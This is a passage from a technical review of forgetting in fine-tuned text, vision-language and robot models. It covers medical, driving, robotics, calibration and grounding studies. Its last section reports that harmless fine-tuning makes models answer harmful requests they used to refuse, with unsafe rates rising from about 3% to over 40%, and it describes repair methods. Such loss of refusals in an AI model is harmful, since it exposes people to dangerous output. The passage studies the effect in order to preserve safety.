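GRPO takes a lot of compute because it generates several answers to every question. The seven-task sequence took 154 hours on eight H800 processors. Filtering out the unrewarded questions reduced this to 87 hours, but lowered final accuracy by 2.5 points and increased forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues found that a short reinforcement run can be enough to produce good supervised data. They stopped GRPO after one pass through the puzzles, when accuracy was still below 5%, collected the model's reasoning, attached the correct solutions, and fine-tuned the original model on both. It learned the puzzles about as well as with full GRPO and kept about as much of its earlier ability. Most of that reasoning had led to wrong answers, so its wording seems to matter more for retention than its correctness.

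Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a 2026 method by Shenfeld and colleagues, needs no rewards. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the model first answers a question $x$ by itself, giving $\hat y$. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also sees a reference answer $y^*$. Training then brings the model's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position in $\hat y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)$$

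The teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the model's own. Ordinary distillation against an earlier model limits how much the new one changes, but here the teacher also provides new information from the reference answer. The method doesn't compare answers within a group, so it needs only one sampled answer per question, and the model can still learn from questions it always gets wrong.

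Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter text model. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest total when the gain on the new task was added to the change on nine tests of earlier abilities.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: earlier abilities | SDFT: gain | SDFT: earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 | +37.0 | −3.2 |
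| Choosing software tools | +28.5 | −2.7 | +28.5 | −2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | +23.3 | −9.9 | +26.7 | −5.4 |

SDFT was clearly better than supervised fine-tuning only on the bar exam. With the loss of earlier abilities limited to three points, it gained 18.5 points there, while supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but its loss of earlier abilities still doubled from 3.2 to 6.4 points when Joshi and colleagues chose settings for chemistry accuracy alone.

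These results come from text-only models. With images, the teacher would also have to connect the reference answer to what the image shows. A model with little knowledge of tissue slides may give poor guidance even with the correct diagnosis in its prompt.

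## Forgetting measured in medicine, driving and robotics

Two groups trained a vision-language model on one medical specialty after another and came to very different conclusions. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on questions about photographs of the back of the eye, then about pathology slides. They report that after 15 passes through the pathology data, a plain LoRA model had lost more than 50% on the eye questions, the mixture-of-experts method MoELoRA more than 20%, and their own method about 5%. In *Replay-free Sequential Fine-tuning of Medical VLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 on pathology, pituitary surgery, blood cells and radiology in turn. They concluded that small, restricted weight updates control forgetting without stored data or extra modules.

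### Why the two medical studies differ

Nejati Manzari and colleagues are inconsistent about what their percentages mean. Their introduction describes the LoRA loss as a share of the model's original accuracy, but their results section mentions only a drop of over 50%, which could also mean percentage points. Their finished model scores 88.4% on the eye dataset, and the original Qwen2.5-VL scores 38.1%. If the LoRA model also started near 88%, losing half of its accuracy would leave 44%, and losing 50 points would leave 38%. Under either reading, the pathology stage erased most or all of the accuracy gained from the eye training. For the 5% figure, the two readings differ by less than a point.

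The method splits each pretrained weight matrix into parts, ordered by how strongly they affect the output, and starts each of eight small experts from a different part. A router activates two experts for each token. All eight experts remain trainable during the pathology stage, and the cause of the low forgetting remains unclear. Across nine medical datasets, every expert received close to an eighth of the tokens, give or take about 10%. These measurements don't support the easiest explanation, which is that eye photographs and tissue slides use different experts, though the router may still separate the datasets in some finer way.

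Li and colleagues report accuracy for the first three specialties. For radiology they use BLEU, which measures the overlap in words and phrases between a generated caption and a reference caption.

| | Pathology | Surgery | Cells | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 12.9 |
| Merged LoRA, right after own stage | 68.9 | 53.4 | 84.3 | 18.1 |
| Merged LoRA, final | 53.6 | 47.1 | 75.6 | 18.1 |
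| Full tuning, right after own stage | 61.2 | 58.0 | 82.1 | 16.2 |
| Full tuning, final | 54.5 | 57.5 | 80.3 | 16.2 |

Full tuning fits their conclusion fairly well, with an average loss of 3.0 points on the first three specialties. LoRA lost 10.1 points on average and 15.3 on pathology. The pathology loss was 22% of its accuracy in that specialty, no better than MoELoRA's result in the other study. Much of the loss came during the radiology stage, the only one with a captioning task. The LoRA model's score on cells fell by 8.8 points in that stage, so part of the loss may be a change in how the model answers. The LoRA run also used batches four times as large for the same number of steps, so it trained on four times as many examples per stage. This may explain why it both learned and forgot more pathology.

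The amount of training differed enormously between the two studies. Nejati Manzari and colleagues list a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 16. With about 22,800 pathology questions, the number in the MLLM-CL training set, 15 passes would take some 21,000 steps. Li and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps per stage at 10⁻⁶. The product of rate and steps, which roughly limits how far AdamW can move a weight, is then about a thousand times larger in the first study. (For LoRA the gap may be smaller. Li and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA on the five MLLM-CL domains, and 10⁻⁶ is so low for a LoRA module that it may be a misprint.)

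The questions differed too. Li and colleagues turned everything except the radiology captions into multiple choice and told the model which format to use, which removes one common source of apparent forgetting. Their results are therefore compatible with the 50% loss. A short, gentle LoRA run on the eye and pathology data would show how much of Sparse Spectral LoRA's advantage remains against a better-tuned baseline.

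### Driving models and rare scenes

Developers of driving systems use vision-language models largely for rare situations, such as geese on the road, that driving datasets hardly cover. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, tested whether this knowledge survives fine-tuning on driving data. They pooled about 200,000 scenes from 15 sources and gave each element of a scene a rarity score:

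$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ is the number that contain element $e$, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With 200,000 images, an element that appears in half of them scores about 0.7, and an element that appears in 20 images scores about 9. Mao and colleagues added up the scores for each image, corrected for images with long lists of objects, and checked the top 2,500 by hand to select 1,000 test scenes.

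Each model then had to name the noteworthy objects in a scene. A language model graded every object as clearly perceived (1), vaguely perceived (0.5) or missed (0), and the model's recall is the mean of these grades. The last column gives the share of the original recall that remained.

| Driving model | Original model | Recall before | Recall after | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | InternVL3-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 75% |
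| ImpromptuVLA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.7 | 32.2 | 68% |
| Mini-InternVL, trained on BDD-X | InternVL2-4B | 37.1 | 19.8 | 53% |
| Mini-InternVL, trained on DriveLM | InternVL2-4B | 37.1 | 13.3 | 36% |
| WiseAD | MobileVLM-V2 | 19.7 | 5.2 | 26% |

The paper gives 30% for WiseAD, which doesn't match its recall figures. Mao and colleagues conclude that training on varied sources protects knowledge. The table is consistent with that, but the models also differ in size, design and training method. The two Mini-InternVL models are a closer comparison, and they show that the choice of a single dataset can matter a lot.

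Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL themselves. Their method, the Driving Expert Adapter, freezes the model and adds learned prompts chosen according to the question and LoRA experts chosen according to the scene.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Recall of rare objects | Traffic questions | Scene descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 28.7 | 56.6 |
| Full tuning | 23.6 | 35.4 | 54.7 |
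| LoRA | 23.8 | 22.3 | 53.1 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 41.0 | 58.8 |

LoRA caused as much forgetting as full tuning here, and it left the model worse at traffic questions than before tuning. The adapter scored best of the three methods on every test, but the model still lost a fifth of its original recall.

A model with low recall may still recognise the objects it leaves out. The test asks for an open list, and a model trained on short driving answers may list fewer objects. Asking directly whether there is a rock in the lane would help to distinguish a shorter answer from a failure to recognise the rock. Either can be dangerous when driving. In one example, RecogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path.

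*AutoMoT* (2026) found a similar trade-off after fine-tuning its vision-language model on two driving datasets. The model became much better at answering what-if questions about planning and slightly better at general scene understanding, but much worse at high-level reasoning outside driving. AutoMoT therefore keeps the general model intact and connects it to a separate action module through shared attention.

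### Learning driving tasks in sequence

A driving model can also forget one driving task while learning another. In *VLM-Assisted Continual learning for Visual Question Answering in Self-Driving*, Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025) divided DriveLM's questions into perception, prediction, planning and behaviour, and trained a small model on them in that order. They scored answers with BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words.

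| Method | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 25.75 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 39.67 |
| Joint training | 49.58 |
| Replay alone | 55.80 |
| Replay, distillation and a penalty on feature changes | 55.33 |

Replay accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The full method did slightly worse than replay alone on this measure, but slightly better on two of the other three. A replay buffer of 1,000 examples already gave a score of 52.0, and a buffer of 8,000 gave 56.5. On a second driving dataset, NuScenes-QA, the full method cut forgetting from 14.4% to 4.5%.

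These figures call for some caution. BLEU measures overlap with the wording of reference answers, so a model that still understands the scene but phrases its answer like the latest task gets a low score. The full method also looks suspiciously sensitive to the weight on distillation. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0.6 lowered BLEU-4 from 55.33 to 34.08, the same score the paper lists elsewhere for a different method.

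### What an update does to the operating domain

Engineers list the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, which the industry standard SAE J3016 calls the operational design domain. ISO 34503 groups these conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's speed). A specification might permit main roads in two named cities, in daylight or light rain, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The developer then collects evidence that the system works under those conditions with a particular set of cameras.

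That evidence applies only to the weights that were tested. If the developer fine-tunes the model on snow scenes to add snow to the list, light rain stays on the list, but the tests supporting it were run on a model that is no longer in the car. Engineers can often argue that a change to one part of a system leaves another unaffected when each function has a separate program, but they cannot argue this for a vision-language model with shared weights. Adding one condition can therefore weaken the evidence for all the others.

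A list of conditions also can't name every object that might turn up. The geese in Mao and colleagues' test scenes could appear on any permitted road in any permitted weather. A model might therefore keep its average score under every listed condition and still miss more of the rare objects it was chosen to handle.

Neither Mao and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues varied the city, the weather or the camera layout separately, so their results show that driving models forget, but not which entries in a specification are most at risk. *ContinualDrive* (2026) benchmarks repeated updates to driving planners, which is closer to the situation of a developer whose cars are already on the road.

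### How a vision-language model learns to control a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot" and produces robot movements, usually several time steps at once. Developers make one by fine-tuning a vision-language model on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. There are three main ways to represent the movements:

- **Action tokens.** The developer divides the range of each movement into small steps and assigns each step to a token, typically one that the model almost never uses.
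- **An action module.** A smaller network reads the vision-language model's internal vectors and produces continuous movements. Many of these modules use flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a movement step by step.
- **Text.** The model writes the movement in ordinary words and numbers.

The first two can do considerable harm to the original model. Training on action tokens repeatedly pushes the model toward outputs to which it assigns almost no probability. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the loss pushes that token's score up with strength $1-p$, which is close to 1 for a token the model almost never uses. An action module starts from random weights, and its early errors send poor training signals back into the pretrained model. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this can damage the model's knowledge and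 slow its training. Robot recordings also contain no ordinary questions and answers, so the loss does nothing to preserve the model's ability to converse about a picture.

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting on standard tests. OpenVLA uses action tokens and started from Prismatic. MolmoAct and π0.5 were trained on general image and text data as well as robot data. VLM2VLA is the paper's own text-based model.

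| Model | Exam questions (MMMU) | Multiple choice (MMStar) | Text in images (TextVQA) | Charts (ChartQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, original | 35.0 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 16.7 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, original | 46.0 | 46.3 | 68.9 | 55.1 |
| VLM2VLA | 42.7 | 48.0 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| VLM2VLA with action tokens | 45.9 | 45.2 | 64.2 | 41.8 |
| MolmoAct | 28.4 | 1.2 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
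| π0.5 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 5.1 |

OpenVLA's zeros probably overstate how much it lost, since random guessing would score about 25% on MMStar. The model also scored zero on the English version of another test, MMBench, but 43.0 on the Chinese version, where Prismatic had scored 55.7. This may be because English prompts resemble robot instructions and trigger action tokens, while Chinese prompts still elicit its older skills.

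*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even steeper drop in Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. After training on robot data alone, the score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score near zero means that the model almost never gave a usable yes or no. The paper, however, concludes that robot training overwrites the visual features needed to answer questions.

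### Writing actions as text

Hancock and colleagues made robot data resemble the text their model had already been trained on. They had Gemini, a Google model, split each recording into steps and describe each step at three levels: a subtask ("move to the object"), a rough direction ("mainly down and slightly right"), and the exact distances written as numbers. They then trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 on these descriptions with LoRA. The resulting model, VLM2VLA, kept at least 85% of Gemma-3's original score on each of their 12 tests and improved on three.

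In an ablation, Hancock and colleagues replaced the digits in the movements with Gemma's ten least likely tokens and changed nothing else. This version retained general skills almost as well, with a clear loss only on charts. The result complicates the explanation, and they conclude that LoRA was mainly responsible for preventing forgetting.

Writing actions as text seems to matter more for using the retained knowledge. In one task, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who does not appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with action tokens in 30%. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few trials, but it is in the same direction as in the other manipulation tasks. A model can evidently answer questions about pictures well and still fail to use that knowledge to guide its movements.

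The approach has practical drawbacks. One cycle of action generation took a median of 6.1 seconds, the model controls the gripper's position but not its rotation, and a separate Gemini model has to check whether each subtask is complete. OpenVLA did better on the two simplest tasks, which resembled the training data. It had been trained on a much larger collection of robot recordings.

### Mixing in web data and blocking gradients

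The most common protection against forgetting is co-training, which mixes questions about ordinary pictures into the robot data. It is a form of replay with general data, and its results in robotics are uneven. MolmoAct still answers questions about charts and documents, but its 1.2% score on MMStar suggests trouble with the answer format. π0.5 did poorly on nearly every test. In *TwinBrainVLA*, training on equal shares of robot data and visual questions also failed to prevent forgetting. Developers have to find a suitable mixture by trial and error, and each trial requires training a model with billions of weights and testing it on a real robot.

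*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tackles the harmful signals from the action module directly. The module reads the vision-language model's vectors through attention. For a position $a$ in the action module, the attention output is

$$o_a = \sum_{j\in \text{VLM}} p_{aj}\,\mathrm{sg}(v_j) + \sum_{j\in \text{action}} p_{aj}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the vector that position $j$ supplies and $p_{aj}$ is the attention weight. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged when the model runs but treats it as a constant during training. The weights $p_{aj}$ treat the vision-language model's side in the same way. The action module can therefore use everything that the larger model computes, but its errors can't change the larger model's weights.

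Blocking alone would give the vision-language model no reason to represent details such as the exact position of a gripper. According to the paper, blocking therefore makes sense only if the model also learns to predict actions itself, as tokens in its text output. Predicting these tokens trains the vision-language model, while the action module learns the continuous movements. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that two models trained this way, a version of π0.5 and the later π0.6, kept their ability to follow spoken-style instructions. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots built on Qwen3-VL, uses the same design because unblocked gradients made it worse at following instructions and at locating rare instruments.

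*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) points out that the original work never tested blocking without the action tokens, so the effects of the two were hard to tell apart. Its experiments vary blocking and action tokens independently. Without action tokens, blocking may remove the only signal that adapts the vision-language model to the robot's task. The paper also questions whether blocking adds any protection when a developer already co-trains on general data.

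A robot that keeps learning new tasks can forget movements as well as language. Earlier work found pretrained robot models surprisingly resistant to this, but *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* argues that existing evaluations systematically overestimate their robustness. In its own tests on real-world data, replay worked only with suitable settings, and how actions were normalised was crucial. Developers usually rescale movements to a standard range. Suppose an output of 1.0 means 5 centimetres when the robot learns the first task, but the scale is changed for the second task so that 1.0 means 10 centimetres. The robot will then overshoot on the first task even if the model still produces the same outputs for it.

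### First-person video, depth images and robot control

In *VISCOP*, Reilly, Govind and colleagues (2025) adapted the video model VideoLLaMA3 to three new domains and tested what it retained. The model had been trained mostly on colour video filmed by an onlooker. The new domains were first-person video, depth images (in which brightness shows distance) and control of a robot arm.

VisCoP freezes the vision encoder and adds 16 trainable vectors, called probes. At every layer of the encoder, the probes use attention to collect information from the image vectors. The language model receives the final probes alongside its usual input, so useful details that the encoder would discard before its last layer can still reach it. The table gives changes in average accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

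| New domain | Method | New domain | Original domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video | Train encoder and projector | +1.24 | +0.18 |
| First-person video | VisCoP | +3.53 | +1.77 |
| Depth images | Train encoder and projector | +15.57 | −3.87 |
| Depth images | VisCoP | +19.27 | +1.84 |
| Simulated robot | Train whole model | +65.13 | −8.87 |
| Simulated robot | VisCoP | +67.82 | −4.58 |
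| Real robot, with real training data | Train whole model | +80.00 | −11.04 |
| Real robot, with real training data | VisCoP | +96.67 | −11.00 |

The harm from training the encoder depended on how different the new images were. Training it on first-person video, which still consists of colour pictures, did no harm, but training it on depth images lowered accuracy on ordinary video.

VisCoP's gains on the original domain come partly from new learning. After training on depth images of activities, it gained 5.6 points on colour videos of the same activities and 5.8 points on descriptions of daily activities. It lost between 0.4 and 1.1 points on the other three tests.

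For robot control, Reilly and colleagues trained the whole language model even when they used VisCoP, and the method protected much less against forgetting. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about daily activities fell from 77.4% to 55.9%, while accuracy on NeXTQA, a general video test, hardly changed. Adding only 1,007 examples from a real robot to the 13,922 simulated ones raised VisCoP's average loss from 4.6 to 11.0 points and removed its advantage in retention. A developer would still be unlikely to leave out the real-robot examples, because they raised VisCoP's success rate on the real robot from 43% to 97%.

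Replay also helps when the viewpoint changes. *CE$^4$L* (2026) trained video models in stages to predict a person's next action. After plain fine-tuning on first-person video, forgetting was 10.4 points for the objects involved and 2.8 for the actions. Replay reduced forgetting to 2.3 and 0.6 points. Forgetting was almost the same on video from an onlooker's viewpoint.

### Correcting a model in a new home

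A household assistant may need to be corrected using only a few pictures taken in the home where it works. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Panos, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with low-resolution images of older people at home, taken by a mounted camera and with faces blurred. LLaVA-1.5 identified the activity in 53.1% of these images, compared with 91.1% of clear, computer-generated pictures of activities from the same list. The model could clearly recognize the activities, so the difficulty lay mostly in the images.

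Their method, LoRSU, therefore updates only the vision encoder, and only a small part of it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the new examples.
2. In each layer, add up the squared gradients for every attention head and select the two heads with the highest totals.
3. Train those heads with LoRA.
4. In the first matrix of each MLP, train only the weights with the largest squared gradients, and freeze everything else.

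Unlike elastic weight consolidation, which needs old data to identify the weights to protect, LoRSU selects the weights to train and so needs only the new data.

Panos and colleagues split the activities into five groups, trained on each in turn, and then tested on all five. They also tested on other datasets to check for forgetting. Each cell gives the change on the home images, then the average change on the other datasets.

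| Method | 5 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning of the encoder | +7.4 / −1.1 | +15.3 / −3.4 | +17.2 / −4.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | +8.5 / −1.0 | +16.0 / −32.5 | +22.4 / −13.4 |
| LoRA on the encoder | −0.1 / −2.8 | +8.5 / −4.4 | +18.2 / −6.3 |
| LoRSU | +3.2 / +0.1 | +10.6 / −0.1 | +19.1 / −0.3 |

LoRSU barely reduced performance on other datasets, but with five examples it learned less than full tuning. Training the same parts of the encoder on the language model's answers, rather than with CLIP's image-text loss, raised the five-example gain to 13.1 points without reducing performance on the other datasets, but took about 25 times as much computation.

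More examples can make an unprotected model worse. On satellite photographs, full tuning of the encoder lowered accuracy on the new domain by 10.3 points with five examples and by 41.4 with fifty. LoRSU raised accuracy by about 7 points in both cases. Full tuning may have changed the encoder so much that the frozen language model could no longer interpret its vectors.

Updating the encoder helps much less when the questions are new. On a test of spatial relations, LoRSU gained 2.3 points with fifty examples, while LoRA on the language model gained 21.9. The small losses on other datasets also call for some caution, because LLaVA initially answered only about 51.5% of those true-or-false spatial questions correctly. A model that had lost all its spatial skill would score almost the same.

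## Reliability after an update: grounding, confidence, refusals and testing

An update can make a model less reliable without changing its accuracy. A model that used to read a bar chart may start guessing the answer from the wording of the question, and its guesses may be right just as often on a familiar test. It may also become more confident than its accuracy justifies, or start answering harmful requests it used to refuse.

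### Right answers without the evidence

An answer is grounded when it depends on the relevant evidence, such as the part of the image that shows the object in question. In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen and colleagues test for this by taking evidence away. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA on eight datasets in turn, from science questions and everyday photographs to charts and scanned documents. In a pilot study, they then examined each saved version of the model as follows:

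1. Measure the model's loss on the correct answer with the full input.
2. Hide one source of evidence at a time, such as regions of the image, text recognised in it, the bars and labels of a chart, or the content words of the question.
3. Record how much each removal raises the loss, and count any fall as zero.
4. Divide each rise by the sum of all the rises, which gives each source a share.
5. Compare these shares with those of a later version of the model.

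If $\ell(y\mid x)$ is the loss on answer $y$ and $x_{-m}$ is the input without source $m$, the share of that source is

$$q_m = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \ell(y\mid x_{-m})-\ell(y\mid x)\big)}{\sum_n \max\big(0,\ \ell(y\mid x_{-n})-\ell(y\mid x)\big)}$$

Suppose that hiding a chart raises the loss by 1.5 and hiding the question's content words raises it by 0.5. The chart's share of the total increase is then 75%. If the increases are 0.4 and 0.6 after an update, the chart's share falls to 40%, though the answer may still be correct. Each share has changed by 0.35, for a total of 0.70. The pilot study classed drift as hidden if this total was at least 0.20 while accuracy had fallen by no more than 2%.

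Accuracy was a poor guide to this drift. Many comparisons between an earlier and a later version showed large drift with less than a 2% drop in accuracy. Distillation from the previous model cut the average accuracy drop from 2.72% to 1.57%, but it helped grounding much less. Among questions that a distilled model answered correctly both before and after later training, the main source of evidence stayed the same in only 54.2% and switched to the wording of the question in 27.8%. Hidden forgetting was also more common on questions whose answers are easy to guess without the picture.

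Their remedy, RCL, adds the comparison to training. It keeps a frozen copy of the previous model, hides each source of evidence in the new domain's examples, and penalises the new model when its shares differ from the frozen copy's. RCL also includes ordinary distillation and a small penalty on weight changes. It stores no old examples, and training took 1.56 times as much computation as plain LoRA. The table's last column shows how often accuracy held up but the use of evidence did not.

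| Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting | Main evidence changed | Hidden forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 48.51 | 18.58 | 42.0 | 61.5 |
| Distillation | 50.88 | 16.45 | 36.1 | 52.9 |
| RCL without the evidence penalty | 61.72 | 5.96 | 25.9 | 30.4 |
| RCL | 64.06 | 4.22 | 14.8 | 12.9 |

The third row shows that the evidence penalty itself adds 2.3 points of accuracy and greatly reduces hidden forgetting. RCL without this penalty is little more than distillation, yet it scores 11 points higher than the distillation baseline, so that baseline may have been badly tuned.

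RCL is trained to reduce the kind of drift that the last two columns measure, so a separate check is more important. When Chen and colleagues removed evidence needed to answer a question, accuracy fell by 18.2 points for RCL and 14.8 for plain LoRA. Harmless changes, such as rephrasing the question or adding slight noise to the image, lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for RCL and 5.7 for plain LoRA. One would expect both results from a model that makes better use of the evidence.

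The size of the problem is much less certain than its existence. The rate of hidden drift for plain LoRA is 14.4% in the pilot study and 61.5% in the later table. Definitions explain some of the gap, since a domain with a large drop in accuracy cannot count as hidden forgetting, but the appendix also describes plots for an unrelated method, which suggests careless editing. Some drift is also harmless, since an answer can have more than one source of support. Chen and colleagues checked 300 high-drift answers from RCL by hand and found that 27.6% had such support, such as a sign that names a shop and a window that shows what it sells.

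### Confidence after fine-tuning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. A tester sorts $n$ answers into groups $G_b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|G_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(G_b)-\text{confidence}(G_b)\big|$$

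If 600 answers have 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and another 400 have 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, compared CLIP's calibration before and after adaptation. The common ways to adapt CLIP made its calibration substantially worse on images that differed from the training data. They traced the problem to adaptation widening the range of the class scores (similarities divided by the temperature) that CLIP converts to probabilities.

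With two classes, a score difference of 1 gives the preferred class a probability of 73%. If adaptation triples the difference, the probability rises to 95%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But if a hospital sends every answer below 90% confidence to a pathologist, the pathologist would no longer review this answer after adaptation.

Their solution is to scale each image's scores back to the range they had in the original CLIP. In its simplest form, with $z$ for the adapted scores and $z^0$ for the original ones, this is

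$$z' = z\cdot\frac{\max z^0-\min z^0}{\max z-\min z}$$

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number keeps their order, so a developer can do this after training without changing any prediction. But if a model has learned a new domain, its confidence there should be higher than CLIP's was, and scaling could make it too low.

A developer can also correct a model's confidence with labelled examples, which need not come from the new domain. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that calibration on one set of classes significantly reduced calibration error on another. One experiment used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 for calibration and harder photographs of other objects for testing. Both sets show everyday objects, so the result may not hold for tissue slides or radar images.

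These measurements cover models that choose among fixed classes. Generative models are harder to assess because the probability of an answer also depends on its wording. A model may assign a high total probability to answers saying that a slide shows a tumour, but divide it among several wordings. After fine-tuning on short, uniform answers, its token probabilities could rise simply because it has learned the format.

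### Unfamiliar inputs

Many systems also use confidence to detect inputs unlike anything in their training data. A standard score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC can stay the same after an update even if the deployed system stops flagging unfamiliar images. For example, a two-class system might flag any image whose top probability is below 80%. If the two class scores differ by 1 for a typical unfamiliar image and by 2 for a familiar one, the top probabilities are 73% and 88%, and the system flags only the unfamiliar image. If an update triples every difference, the probabilities rise to 95% and 99.8%. The AUROC is unchanged because the images are still ranked in the same order, but the system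 now accepts both. The threshold therefore has to be checked after each update. The test images also need review, since pathology slides should stop counting as unfamiliar once the model has learned pathology.

Sekeh and Wisell measured this kind of detection in CLIP models during sequential training. They report that it improved when they chose the training order by the similarity between image and text vectors. However, their training loss for these tests included a term that encourages uncertainty on unfamiliar images. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term, so their results give little evidence of how much a typical update would worsen detection.

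### Refusals after harmless training

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later training on harmless data can weaken this behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this effect in text-only models in 2023. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets.

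The loss can be severe in vision-language models. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, gave a LLaVA-1.5 model safety training and then fine-tuned it on six harmless datasets, including driving, finance and science questions. The unsafe rate in the table is the share of harmful requests that did not receive a safe response, averaged over three tests. The mean task score includes a caption score that can exceed 100, so it is not a percentage.

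| Method | Mean task score | Backward transfer | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the six datasets | 11.78 | | 2.86 |
| Plain sequential training | 65.68 | −25.62 | 42.56 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.85 | −24.90 | 42.35 |
| SEFE | 66.49 | −20.83 | 42.46 |
| Replay of old tasks | 69.25 | −21.40 | 31.07 |
| Safe Delta | 73.32 | −6.91 | 5.02 |
| HPA | 75.73 | −4.87 | 4.75 |

The unsafe rate rose most on harmful instructions paired with harmless images, from 0.2% to 76.9%. Methods designed to protect task accuracy did little or nothing to preserve refusals. SEFE reduced task forgetting by almost five points but left the unsafe rate unchanged.

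The starting model was unusual, though, because it could hardly follow ordinary instructions in the required form. It scored 0.04% on the finance questions and 0.02% on questions about text in images. Unsafe answers may have increased partly because the model had learned to follow instructions of any kind. A commercial model with much more general and safety training might lose less safety.

HPA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, repairs the weights after each training stage. For every weight in a layer, it computes a safety score:

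$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{\big(W^{\text{old}}_{ij}-W^{\text{new}}_{ij}\big)^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad H = 2X^\top X$$

Here $X$ holds the layer's inputs for eight harmful requests, each paired with the safety-trained model's own safe reply. The score is high if training changed the weight a lot and these requests depend on it strongly. HPA computes a corresponding score from 128 examples of the new task. It then restores some of the matrix's columns to their old values, from about 15% in the first layer to 5% in the last, giving priority to columns that matter for safety but not for the task. It also removes the part of the remaining update that points along the old weights. HPA's accuracy on the most recent dataset was 52.4%, compared with 56.6% for plain training.

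Careful screening of the training data still matters. When one example in a thousand was harmful, the unsafe rate was 58.2% after plain training, 24.3% with Safe Delta and 7.2% with HPA.

As with much other forgetting, a model that loses refusals may keep the underlying knowledge. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 text-only models after harmless fine-tuning. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal vectors could still detect harmful requests from the vectors of models whose refusals had weakened. The change appeared later, at the last token before the reply, and was larger in models that had lost more of their refusals. This suggests that a repair may only need to restore the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach by preserving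 the internal structure behind refusals during training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it kept much more of the model's safety than plain LoRA did, with competitive maths scores.

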